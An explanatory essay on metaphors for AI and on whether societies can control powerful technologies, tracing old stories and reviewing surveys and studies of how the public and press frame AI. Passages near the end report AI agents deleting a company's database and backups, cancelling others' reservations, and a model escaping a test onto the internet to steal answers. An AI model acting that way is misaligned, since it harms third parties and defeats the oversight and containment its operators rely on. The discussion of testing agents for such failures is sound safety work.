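# Public metaphors for AI and the controllability of powerful technologies

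## Metaphors, control and the expectation of control

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it as a dangerous power that has reached people who are not ready for it. Their metaphors are mostly old ones, such as a genie, Pandora's box, or a spell that a sorcerer's apprentice cannot stop. Each carries an expectation about whether anyone can control the power. Researchers in communication and psychology study whether such language changes what people expect, while historians and political scientists study whether societies have in fact controlled powerful technologies. In public debate, people confuse these two questions and often use a vivid comparison in place of evidence about the technology.

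The image of a bomb in a child's hands shows how a metaphor can introduce an expectation of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the comparison a well-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far surpass human ability. Bostrom wrote that people facing this prospect are like small children playing with a bomb, because of the mismatch between the plaything's power and the players' immaturity.

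A version of the scene has happened without AI. The Latin Times reported that a boy at a primary school in Osmaston, England, pulled a hand grenade out of his pocket during an assembly. It was a family heirloom, and his parents did not know he had it. The head teacher took it from him, put it behind a stout tree in the car park and moved the other children to safety while bomb disposal experts came. The grenade turned out to be inactive. The story has a giver (the family, unwittingly), a holder (an innocent boy), a danger (the blast) and a remedy (an adult takes the grenade away), which most listeners will have thought of before they hear it.

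When a speaker calls AI a bomb in a child's hands, the listener has to fill the same four places. The giver becomes the companies and researchers who build AI. The holder might be the public, a government or a single reckless firm; for Bostrom it is humanity as a whole, so the giver and the holder are the same people. The danger becomes sudden and total, which poorly describes harms that build up over years, such as the slow loss of a skill. The remedy requires an adult, who might be a regulator or a body of scientists, but Bostrom's answer was that there is no grown-up in sight. A listener who accepts that answer also accepts a claim about control, perhaps without having noticed any argument for it.

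The scene supports more than one conclusion, however. One is to take the device away, which worked in Osmaston because there was one grenade, the boy gave it up, and an adult had authority and could telephone experts. Another is to teach the child, which is the approach of Moldova's emergency service, IGSU. Its notice to parents, *Unexploded Ordnance*, warns that children may find old shells in a wood or a park, and gives one rule to pass on: do not touch it, step back and call 112. A third is that it is too late, which Bostrom's version can suggest because the device is ticking. There are also many children, each holding a trigger, as *Superintelligence 29*, a summary of the book's closing pages, recounts, so one sensible child who puts the thing down does not make the others safe. Yet Bostrom did not conclude that effort was useless, and the passage ends with a call to bring every human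 resource to bear on the problem. A reader who remembers only the ticking comes away expecting control to fail, which Bostrom did not argue.

All three versions of the story open when the bomb already exists, so nobody in them can decide not to make one. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) starts with a cable car stopped at the top of a San Francisco hill, above tracks that nobody has checked. The safe course there is to leave the brakes on, and the blame falls on whoever releases them. The choice between the two scenes matters a good deal for machines that nobody has yet built, because only in the cable car scene can people still decide not to go ahead.

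### Metaphor, analogy and frame

In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas (2023) distinguishes metaphors from analogies, which people mix up in everyday speech. A metaphor is an implied comparison between two unlike things that have something in common. An analogy is a comparison used to explain or predict, such as arguing that because AI resembles a bomb in some respects, it will probably resemble one in another. Maas then uses the words more or less interchangeably because research on cognition suggests that people process the two in similar ways, so "metaphor" can serve for both.

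A frame is broader than a metaphor and need not contain one. It is a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes, judgements and remedies stand out. Research that Maas cites found that policymakers tend to define AI by how far it performs like a human, while AI researchers more often define it by its technical functions. Both definitions are literal, but the first may turn policymakers' attention toward future threats.

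Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each leads policymakers to emphasise. If AI is a product, product safety law applies, and control looks like routine work for an existing agency. If AI is a god or a demon, it is a force beyond human understanding or control. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and these comparisons have very different implications for whether such weapons are legal. Any new technology resembles several things at once, so someone always has to choose which comparison to use, and that person may already have a policy in mind.

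Even metaphors from the same field can create opposite expectations of control. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth compares two Cold War images of nuclear rivalry. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. The scorpions may deter each other for decades, but in Schelling's room an accident is enough to cause a catastrophe. Kluth thinks Schelling's image describes the AI race better.

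Comforting metaphors also prejudge whether AI can be controlled. Fair Observer's *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI* objects to the word "guardrail" because a steel rail can stop only solid objects such as cars, whereas AI, it says, flows around barriers like water. The criticism of "guardrail" is fair, but water is a metaphor too, and it prejudges the question the other way by implying that AI can't be contained.

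### Four kinds of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. People want the sun to rise and it does, but they do not control it, because it would rise anyway. Similarly, a society that goes without a technology nobody wanted has not exercised control. Restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or deploy a technology, therefore counts as control only where someone had reason to want it.

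Chin and colleagues also insist that control is a matter of degree, and that one must always ask who has it and at what level. A company may control its AI model while no government controls the company. For a whole technology, there are four things that a society might control:

- whether anyone builds it;
- who gets it;
- how people use it, and what harm it does;
- whether anyone can withdraw it once it is in the world.

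The old shells in Moldova show that these kinds of control don't always occur together. Today's government had no say in whether wartime armies made the shells. It cannot choose who comes across one, and it cannot remove them all while nobody knows where they lie. It can still try to keep people from getting hurt, with a rule that a child can remember and a telephone number to call. A yes-or-no answer to whether the shells are "under control" would leave out most of this.

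The same goes for sayings about technology. "The genie will not go back into the bottle" means that an invention cannot be withdrawn. That may well be true of a given invention, but a society may still be able to decide who uses it and how much damage it does.

### Believing in danger and believing in control

Perceived controllability is how far people believe that someone can control a technology, which may differ from how far anyone actually can. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction for individuals. Chin and colleagues cite a 1996 framework by the psychologist Ellen Skinner that separates objective control from subjective control.

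Two related beliefs are collective efficacy and fatalism. The first is that people acting together, or their institutions, can solve a problem. The second is that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. Someone who thinks that a good regulator could keep AI safe, but that the present one never will, lacks collective efficacy without being fatalistic. Figures from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggest that many Americans reason in something like this way. In February 2026, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The figure rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The White House had changed hands in between, while AI had changed in the same way for both parties, so the answers probably reflect trust in whoever holds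 office more than views about what is possible with the technology.

Fatalism matters in practice because people who think an outcome is certain have little reason to resist it. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quoted the opposite view from Avriel Epps, an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, who said that "Nothing in the future is inevitable". The same article reported that a record number of planned data centers were canceled in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from local communities. It is unclear how many of these cancellations local opposition caused, but residents probably would not have objected if they had thought the data centers were inevitable.

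These beliefs are distinct from the belief that AI is dangerous. Petrol is dangerous, but filling stations sell it to millions of people every day with few accidents, whereas no academy has ever managed to control slang, which is harmless. In Pew's survey, 67% of respondents doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, but only 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society.

Many studies measure how dangerous people think AI is but not whether they think it can be controlled. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. Respondents rated AI's likely effects in 13 areas, from jobs to children's safety, and in the summer round 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither survey asked whether anyone can control AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues,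 2026) found that 48.6% of US adults thought AI mostly or very risky for society. Its closest question about control found that 41.5% agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, can only do what humans tell it to do. People could agree with that and still doubt that AI can be controlled, because a system that follows every instruction could still reach the wrong people. Academic work often has the same focus on risk, as in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares how experts and the public weigh AI's risks, benefits and overall value. An exception is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which treats perceived risk and trust in institutions to regulate and control AI as separate variables.

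Wanting control over AI is also different from expecting it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

One poll does measure separately whether people see a danger in advanced AI, what they want done about it and what they expect to happen. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 2,000 US adults. Asked about "superhuman" AI, 66% said the risk of its becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it, and 64% thought developers should never build it or should first confirm that it was safe and controllable. Yet 67% expected someone to develop it, and only 23% expected anything to prevent that. These expectations are not necessarily fatalistic, because a respondent might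 believe that governments could stop the work but expect them not to try. The forecast also concerns only the first kind of control, over whether anyone builds the technology.

### Two questions and the evidence for each

Experiments can test whether metaphors of the unprepared user, such as the child with the bomb, change how far people expect societies to control AI, at least in the short term. Researchers give similar groups of people different wordings and compare their answers. Studying texts can show which metaphors people use and what those metaphors imply, but not how readers interpret them. Surveys record beliefs, but if one found that fatalists tend to favor the genie metaphor, researchers could not tell from it whether the metaphor had made people fatalistic or they had chosen it because they already were.

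Determining whether societies have controlled earlier powerful technologies requires theories of how technologies develop, histories of particular cases, comparisons across many cases, and by now the record of attempts to control AI itself. Evidence about language doesn't bear on this question. How many people a metaphor influences is a separate matter from whether it is right about the technology, so a widely influential metaphor might be wrong and an accurate one might have no influence.

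A metaphor's popularity is no evidence of its accuracy. Maas notes that analogies spread because they are quick, memorable and easy to share. The comparison of data to oil, for example, has shaped policy debate even though, as Maas points out, it leaves out everything that happened to the data before someone collected it. Maas also says that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems true of the comparison itself but not of the expectation it carries, which can be wrong. The expectation that nobody can withdraw a powerful technology once it has spread is a claim about the world, and past cases can count against it.

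Past cases have their own weakness, a selection effect, because some are more likely than others to be recorded. An arms race or an explosion leaves extensive records, while a project that its engineers quietly dropped may leave only a few memos. A list of famous technologies therefore tends to include only those that people built.

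## Stories about power given to people who are not ready for it

Most people know these stories as proverbs, which keep one moment, such as the lid coming off or the genie coming out, and leave out what the characters could have done before it and what they did after. The full stories differ on who was at fault, and in several of them someone regains control.

### The old stories

The oldest of these stories is in Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a Greek poem from around 700 BC. In the English translation in the online Perseus library, Zeus hides fire from human beings, and Prometheus steals it back for them in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus promises to give men an evil thing in return for the fire. He has the gods make Pandora and sends her to Prometheus's brother, Epimetheus. Prometheus had warned his brother to send back any gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepts her and understands his mistake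 only afterwards. Pandora then takes the lid off a great jar, and countless plagues spread over land and sea. Nobody in Hesiod's version forbids her to open the jar, which became a box only when Erasmus retold the story in the sixteenth century.

The technology in this myth is fire, which people keep. The jar is a punishment that a hostile god devised, so calling an invention a Pandora's box treats the technology and the punishment as the same thing. In Hesiod, as in the proverb, the plagues can't be put back, and diseases arrive without warning because Zeus took away their voices. But Epimetheus could have refused the gift before the jar was opened, and he had good advice to do so.

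Translations differ on what stays in the jar. In the Perseus translation it is Hope, and the lid stops her from flying out, by the will of Zeus. In another translation, *Hesiod ‘Works and Days’ 54-105*, it is "Anticipation", and Pandora closes the lid herself. Readers have long argued over whether the jar keeps hope safe for people or keeps it from them. A speaker who ends a warning about AI by saying that hope remained has chosen the first, kinder reading.

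Ovid's Phaethon is closer to the child with the bomb. In *Metamorphoses Book II*, in Kline's English translation, the sun god Phoebus swears to grant his son any favour, and the boy asks to drive the chariot of the sun for a day. Phoebus regrets the oath at once but cannot take it back. He says that not even Jupiter could handle these horses and begs the boy to choose something else. When that fails, he hurriedly tells him to spare the whip, hold the reins hard, follow the wheel marks and keep to the middle of the sky. The horses notice that their load is too light and bolt. Phaethon does not know the road, and he drops the reins when he sees the Scorpion. Cities burn and rivers dry up until Jupiter, who has no rain left to send, kills Phaethon with a lightning bolt.

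More lessons would have solved only part of the problem, because Phaethon was also too light and too weak to control the chariot. Phoebus admits that he was wrong to promise his son a wish before he knew what the boy would ask for. Most retellings end with the disaster, but Ovid continues the story. Phoebus rounds up the horses, and Jupiter checks the walls of heaven for damage and restores the springs and the grass. Nobody proposes getting rid of the chariot, because the world needs the sun, so it goes back to Phoebus, the only driver who can manage it.

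In the best-known story about a genie in a bottle, the genie goes back in, contrary to the saying that he won't. The story, "The Fisherman and the Jinni", belongs to *The Thousand and One Nights*, whose oldest known fragment dates from 879 and which reached European readers in a French translation of 1704. In Richard Burton's Victorian translation, a poor fisherman nets a brass jar with a lead seal and opens it, hoping to sell it. King Solomon had shut a rebellious jinni inside. During his first century under the sea, the jinni vowed to make his rescuer rich. After four hundred years he was ready to grant three wishes, but still nobody came, and he swore to kill whoever freed him. The fisherman asks him, in the holy Name on Solomon's seal, how such a huge body fitted into the jar. The jinni turns to smoke and goes back inside to show him, and the fisherman puts the lid back on.

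The jinni in this scene grants no wishes. He understands that the fisherman wants to live, but he intends to kill him anyway. The fisherman needs more than cunning to survive. Burton writes in a note that the jinni enters the jar because the Name compels him, not out of mere stupidity. In the version by Lane and Lanepoole, *The Story Of The Fisherman Continued*, the jinni then tries to escape and finds that the mark of the seal holds him. The fisherman wins because someone made a working seal long before his time and he still has it. He threatens to throw the jar back into the sea and build a house on the shore to warn others against fishing there, much as Moldova warns children about old shells. Later in the tale he lets the jinni out again in return for an oath, which the jinni keeps.

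In Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (*Der Zauberlehrling*), an apprentice left alone copies his master's magic and orders a broom to fetch water for a bath. He forgets the word that stops the broom, so he splits it with a hatchet, and then two brooms fetch water. When the master returns, the apprentice cries out that he cannot get rid of the spirits he summoned, which is the line people quote. The master regains control by ordering the brooms into the corner, and he sets what amounts to a licensing rule by saying that only he may summon the spirits.

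Goethe's source was Lucian's satire *Philopsuedes sive incredulus*, which *Egyptian wisdom* (Harland, 2022) places around the 160s AD. In it, a man named Eucrates claims that all this happened to him in Egypt, with a pestle. His teacher shared every secret except the spell, so Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard its three syllables. He could not reverse the spell because he had never learned how, not because he had forgotten. The teacher came back, stopped the flood and left him for good. Another guest asks whether Eucrates can still bring a pestle to life. He says that he can, but that he could not turn it back and it would flood the house. He apparently leaves the power unused, which is an easy kind of restraint because the house is his own.

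De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, complains that Disney's *Fantasia* made the flood harmless, because the master undoes it in a second. De Backer also thinks the AI version differs from Goethe's because the word that stops the flood has not been forgotten. AI companies can shut their systems down, but they would lose the most by doing so. On that reading, training a better apprentice would not help, because he already knows the word and has reasons not to use it.

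In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), no master can step in to stop what the scientist has made. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes it as a story about a scientist who created life and failed to take responsibility for it. This fits the novel, in which Victor Frankenstein runs from the creature on the night it wakes. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family, meets with violence wherever it shows itself, and turns to murder, which it blames on its misery. It then asks Victor for a companion. He starts work on one but tears the unfinished body apart, afraid that the two would have children who might threaten humanity. This is the clearest case of restraint in any of these stories, because the creature badly wanted the companion. But it gives Victor no control over the first creature, which kills his closest friend and his bride in revenge.

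### Modern versions

Twentieth-century writers kept the unprepared user but mostly dropped the magic. *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924) answered a hopeful book by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Russell's long experience of statesmen had made him fear that science would serve the power of dominant groups instead of human happiness. He compared modern populations to Icarus, whose father taught him to fly and who died of his own rashness. The comparison doesn't fit the argument very well, because Icarus chose his own course, whereas Russell's populations suffer from their rulers' choices. Russell went on to consider, without much enthusiasm, a remedy that follows from the argument and not from the myth, a world government that would probably begin with one country dominating the others.

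General Omar Bradley, the US Army's chief of staff, spoke to the Boston Chamber of Commerce on 10 November 1948, three years after Hiroshima. In *Armistice Day Address*, Bradley (1948) called the world one of "nuclear giants and ethical infants" and said that its "moral adolescents" might trap humanity. Later copies differ in wording. The Spectator (1948) printed "too many men of science" that December, where the address as now published has only "many". A quotation website, under the heading *Armistice Day address*, dates the speech a day late and replaces "infants" with "midgets", which loses the suggestion that people could mature ethically.

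The passage sounds despairing on its own, but the rest of the speech does not. Bradley defended the American offer to place the secret of the bomb under the United Nations, with inspectors free to go anywhere, and said peace was well worth the loss of secrecy and sovereignty. He also warned Americans against treating war as certain, since a country that did so would spend its wealth on arms and destroy its own freedom. The Spectator's columnist admired the passage but remarked that people had said such things rather often before, and asked what the way out was. Bradley said democracy and others might say Christianity, the columnist wrote, but how was anyone to convert the totalitarians? The objection is fair to most metaphors of immaturity, since people who use them call for growing up without explaining how. It is less fair to Bradley, because his plan for inspection did not depend on anyone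 becoming wiser first.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener traced the danger to literal obedience rather than immaturity. In a 1960 article in *Science*, and again in the book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he compared automatic machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants what people ask for rather than what they mean. One of his examples was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a charm for £200 and receives it as compensation after a factory machine kills his son. The man is sensible and his wish is modest, so more maturity would hardly have helped. Wiener advised people to be very sure of the purpose they give a machine, above all when it works too fast for anyone to step in. The 1960 article also mistakenly lists the fisherman's jinni among these literal-minded powers, though the fisherman never gives him an order that he could misread.

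In 2009 the biologist E. O. Wilson said that humanity has Palaeolithic emotions, medieval institutions and god-like technology. Only the emotions are part of human nature, though people tend to quote the whole remark as a judgment on it. Institutions can change within a lifetime, so the remark allows for better laws even if instincts stay the same. Nick Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children with a bomb makes such improvement seem less likely, because it includes no adults.

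Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares humanity to an adolescent in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the essay's publication on Monday, 26 January. The title comes from a scene in the film *Contact*, where an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei warns that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubts that its institutions are mature enough. He does not identify who is handing over the power in that sentence, although he runs one of the companies doing so.

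The adolescence metaphor implies that nobody can avoid the transition to powerful AI, but also that people can get through it, as most adolescents survive. Amodei is close to fatalistic about the arrival of powerful AI, calling the rite of passage inevitable, but he is hopeful about limiting the harm. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* retells the essay as the story of a teenager with the keys to a supercar. Unlike adolescence, this version allows for withholding the power, because a parent can refuse to hand over the keys.

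Raghavan and Schneier's essay in *Lawfare* (2 September 2026) follows Wiener's argument. They define a genie as a creature that grants a wish exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret, and they say that AI companies have put genies in everyone's hands. In two examples from 2026, an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups, and another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. But they reject the proverb's fatalism. They argue that sellers presented each earlier wave of automation as inevitable, but laws, unions, standards, courts and public opinion eventually shaped all of them, usually after much preventable damage.

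### The same questions for each story

| Story | Who hands over the power? | What does the holder lack? | Can anyone undo it? | What would have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesiod's Pandora | Zeus, in revenge | Foresight | No | Sending the gift back |
| Ovid's Phaethon | His father, under oath | Strength and skill | Jupiter stops it by killing the driver, then repairs the earth | Not promising blindly |
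| The fisherman | Nobody; he opens the jar | Knowledge of what is inside | Yes, with a trick and the old seal | Leaving the seal alone |
| Lucian's pestle | Nobody; the pupil steals the spell | The half that reverses it | Yes, the teacher can | Teaching both halves, or guarding both |
| Goethe's broom | Nobody; the master is out | Skill: he forgets the word | Yes, the master can | Practising under supervision |
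| Shelley's *Frankenstein* | The maker himself | Responsibility | No; Victor dies in pursuit | Caring for the creature, or not making it |
| Russell's Icarus | Scientists | Restraint, and rulers with good aims | Not the knowledge, only its use | A world government |
| Bradley's infants | Scientists | Wisdom and conscience | Partly, through international control | Inspection, and preventing war |
| Wiener's monkey's paw | Whoever sets the machine's purpose | Clear wording | Only if someone can step in quickly enough | Checking the purpose first |
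| Wilson's remark | Humanity itself | Suitable emotions and institutions | Wilson's remark leaves this open | Better institutions, by implication |
| Bostrom's children | Humanity itself | Maturity | No adult can | Every child putting the bomb down |
| Amodei's adolescence | AI companies | Mature institutions | Not the arrival, but much of the harm | Care by companies and well-aimed rules |
| Raghavan and Schneier's genies | AI companies | Wording that covers everything they mean | Society can reshape the technology, often late | Limits on what agents may do |

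In four of the six old stories, somebody stops the runaway power. In three of these, it is a superior of the person using the power (Jupiter, the Egyptian teacher and the old sorcerer), and in the fourth the fisherman saves himself. None of the modern versions has a superior who could step in. Russell wanted to create one, and Bostrom says outright that there is none. The others rely on someone taking care in advance, or on rules agreed by people who are no wiser than the rest. A listener who hears "sorcerer's apprentice" and expects a master to return gets that expectation from Goethe, and nothing in the modern arguments supports it.

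Stories like these show which expectations about power are available in a culture, but not which ones people hold. An English speaker can draw on Pandora, whose plagues never return to the jar, or on the fisherman who gets his jinni back inside, and we can't tell from the stories alone which one shapes anyone's view of AI. The number of stories that end in disaster is also weak evidence of what people believe, because a story in which Phoebus refused Phaethon the chariot would not have lasted two thousand years. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that frightening tales about AI reveal more about people than about language models. That may be true of the people who tell them, but it doesn't establish how the tales affect listeners. In Lucian's satire, the sceptic Tychiades begs the company to stop telling frightening tales because two boys are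 in the room and the tales will stay with them for life. He may have been right, but Lucian never reports what the boys came to believe.

### Three faults and their remedies

People who compare AI to one of these stories often confuse three different problems: an immature user, a power that follows commands too literally, and a creature with its own aims.

Phaethon is the clearest example of an immature user. His father drives the same chariot safely every day, so the problem is the driver, not the chariot or the instructions. The remedy is to control who drives, by refusing some people and first training others on something easier to control. Societies already do this with driving licences and prescription drugs.

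King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he could not eat. His story shows what happens when a power grants a request literally. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, doubt that anyone can word a request completely. They repeat an old joke in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. Incomplete wording rarely matters between people, because the listener works out what the speaker meant. An AI agent might take a request for coffee too literally and buy a plantation. It might also do exactly what its user wanted but harm other people, for example by breaking into an airline's booking system to get a seat.

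The remedies therefore concern the machine more than the user. Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring how far an agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would understand the request to mean. Testers would plant tempting shortcuts in a task, run the same model with different degrees of freedom to act, and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also check that the agent finishes its work, because an agent that refused every request would avoid these failures too. A company could use the results to decide which limits on an agent's tools are worth imposing.

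The jinni and Frankenstein's creature both understand people well enough but want something else, so neither a licence nor careful wording would have helped against them. Confinement worked on the jinni, and later so did an oath. Victor might have influenced what his creature wanted by caring for it from the start, or he could have chosen not to make it. The corresponding measures for AI are to contain a system, to shape its aims in training, or not to build it.

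Fixing one fault can leave another in place or make it worse. Amodei's essay treats an AI with hostile aims and an AI that faithfully serves a terrorist or a dictator as separate dangers. Perfect obedience would remove the hostile aims but give the dictator a better tool. Real incidents can also be hard to classify. Raghavan and Schneier describe a July 2026 test in which OpenAI asked an unreleased model to attempt a hacking exercise, and the model broke out onto the internet and into another company to steal the answers. They count the model as a genie, which completes its task in a way nobody intended. Someone who thought the model had wanted to escape would ask for stronger containment before clearer limits on the task. Goethe's apprentice made that kind of mistake. His broom was only carrying out his order, but he decided it was a spiteful creature from hell and split it with a hatchet,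 which left him with two brooms.

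## The metaphors used by the press, politicians and AI companies

Researchers study which images people use for AI by collecting speeches, news reports and online comments and counting the comparisons in them. In one large sample of political debate, people from AI companies talked mainly about a race, while mythical images from old stories, such as genies and monsters, stood out only among the public.

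### How researchers count frames

The researcher first chooses the texts, which affects the result because a parliamentary hearing and a comment thread attract different speakers. The researcher then defines categories clearly enough that two people would put the same passage in the same category. Coders mark each category they find in the texts, and the researcher compares the totals between groups or over time.

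Some studies of AI borrow their categories from *A typology of frames specific to science-related issues*, a list for science news by the communication researchers Matthew Nisbet and Dietram Scheufele. The list includes social progress, economic development, morality and scientific uncertainty. Another frame, called Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science, presents an issue as needing precaution against a possible catastrophe. This frame can also be fatalistic: "action is futile, path is chosen, no turning back".

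The Pandora's box frame covers both calls for precaution and fatalism. Only the call for precaution leaves room for control, but coders put both in the same category, so a count of these frames measures alarm rather than fatalism. Some later definitions leave precaution out. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, a study of American focus groups on deepfakes, describes the frame only as presenting science as a source of unanticipated and uncontrollable problems.

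*Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, published before ChatGPT's release, applied Nisbet's frames to 136 news articles about medical AI. Social progress appeared in 131 of them and Pandora's box, the frame for warnings of runaway technology, in six. The researchers then merged Pandora's box and four other rare frames into one called "Alternative Perspectives", because the same few articles contained most of them. That was reasonable with only nine such articles, but the merged total alone does not show how many used the Pandora's box frame.

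Researchers use software to analyse larger collections, which contain far more text than human coders can handle. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) labelled sentences by the kind of situation they describe and the part AI plays in it. For example, in a sentence about artists warning against AI images, the situation is a warning and AI is its topic. It then compared the totals before and after ChatGPT's release. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) used a program to find clusters of related words in news and on Twitter, which the researchers then had to interpret and name. News dealt more with components, such as smart home devices, and Twitter more with issues, such as European law.

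### Races, journeys, wars and buildings

In *Narrative Frames* (2026), Daniel Stone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, developed a set of categories specifically for metaphors. Stone began with 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database of common English ones, and grouped them by image, so that battlefields and invasions both went under war. Some fit two groups, such as the future of a nation described as the path of a boat, which could be a journey or a machine. Stone chose journey because the phrase stresses movement. Stone then compared the list with 82 studies of political language and ended up with 49 frames, 22 main ones and 27 nested inside them. Race is nested under journey, for example, and the mythical frame has a classical branch, where Pandora would presumably belong.

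Stone had already presented results from this approach in a Cambridge talk. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, described a sample of over 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US. Much of it came from committee hearings, and the public's words came from social media comments on the proceedings.

| Speakers | Frames they used most, according to Stone |
|---|---|
| Political leaders | Building, journey, war |
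| Legislators | War, journey, machine |
| Civil servants | Journey |
| AI companies and industry | Race, often with substance or car |
| Advocates and academics | War, journey, ecosystem, building and many others |
| The public | War, mythical, machine, transaction |

The four main frames carry different expectations of control. The race frame treats the competition as already under way, so the rules concern how companies compete, not whether they should. Stone cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told a US congressional committee that companies were racing to be first and that testing should happen at regular checkpoints. Stone interprets such rules as mainly making the eventual winner legitimate. That seems too strong, because a checkpoint can also stop a company from going further.

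Civil servants who say they are "on a journey" with a technology imply that someone is steering, but if they never name the destination, nobody can judge whether they are on course. People who use war language call on everyone to act together, which assumes that action can work. But a war needs an enemy and some idea of victory, and Stone found that advocates agreed on neither. The building metaphor is the most favourable to early control, because builders need a plan and sound foundations, and the building can collapse if they cut corners.

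The 2026 paper supports the categories but not these results, because it explains how Stone built the list but does not report the 300,000-word study. It also says that future work should test whether different coders would agree, which matters when one person decides whether a metaphor counts as a journey or a race. The talk ranks the frames but gives no counts. Some phrases that the talk presents as examples from the sample appear in the paper as general illustrations, and one of them is about combating misinformation in the talk but climate change in the paper. The table is therefore better treated as an informed reading of the debate than as a measurement.

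Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies, reports that media research repeatedly finds AI described as a human being, an animal or a natural force, and its development as a war or a race. Research on the EU's AI Act found metaphors of journeys, wars and tools. A sequel, *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), describes a shift from crystal balls and oracles in 2024 to distorting mirrors and theft in 2025. But the 2024 metaphors came from public discussion and the 2025 ones from academic papers, so part of the change may reflect the difference in sources.

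### How a comparison can influence policy

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, covering what it is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. Maas also identifies five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology.

1. **Invention.** Calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car.
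2. **Research into effects.** Comparing software code with legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society.
3. **The political agenda.** Campaigns that stressed gruesome injuries helped to win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
4. **Policymaking.** Early debates about nanotechnology drew on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, which directed attention to particular risks and remedies.
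5. **Laws and courts.** Artists suing the makers of image generators called them collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Opponents preferred the image of an art inspector who only takes measurements, which would make the training easier to defend under copyright law.

These cases make it plausible that metaphors influence policy, but they don't prove it, because the decisions might have been the same with other words. For example, the US military called the internet a "domain" of conflict, like land or sea, and later created a Cyber Command, which it might have wanted anyway. Maas also cautions that metaphors don't have absolute power over policy.

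The rules that seem natural for AI depend on whether people compare it to a tool, a weapon or electricity. Maas links the tool metaphor to questions of reliability and engineering, which suggest setting product standards, training users and holding them responsible for misuse. In radiology, according to a study that Making Science Public cites, "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor, while "assistant" or "ally" lets it shift toward the machine. Because people can put a tool down, the word also makes AI sound easy to withdraw. Critics object that it makes AI sound neutral and hides the values its makers built into it.

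Comparing AI to a weapon raises questions about how it spreads, whether anyone can trace it, and whether terrorists might get it. Licences, export controls and treaties then seem the obvious response. Comparing AI to electricity presents it as something every industry uses, and Maas connects this comparison with effects on jobs and inequality. It suggests safety codes and help for people who aren't yet connected, and a proposal to withdraw the technology would sound absurd. The two comparisons therefore support opposite policies on access. An AI system that can help both a chemistry student and a poisoner fits both, but a government cannot restrict it and spread it to everyone at once.

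### The words of September 2026

Several of these images appeared together in a public argument in September 2026. It began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted Coxon's charge that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon called their safety work inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake.

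Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The prediction is terrifying, but the metaphors of racing and gambling leave room for control, because people can choose to stop doing either. In an interview with CBS News, Coxon instead said that AI's development did not look that different from *The Terminator* (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026). In that film the machines have already turned on their makers, so it would be too late to ask companies to behave better.

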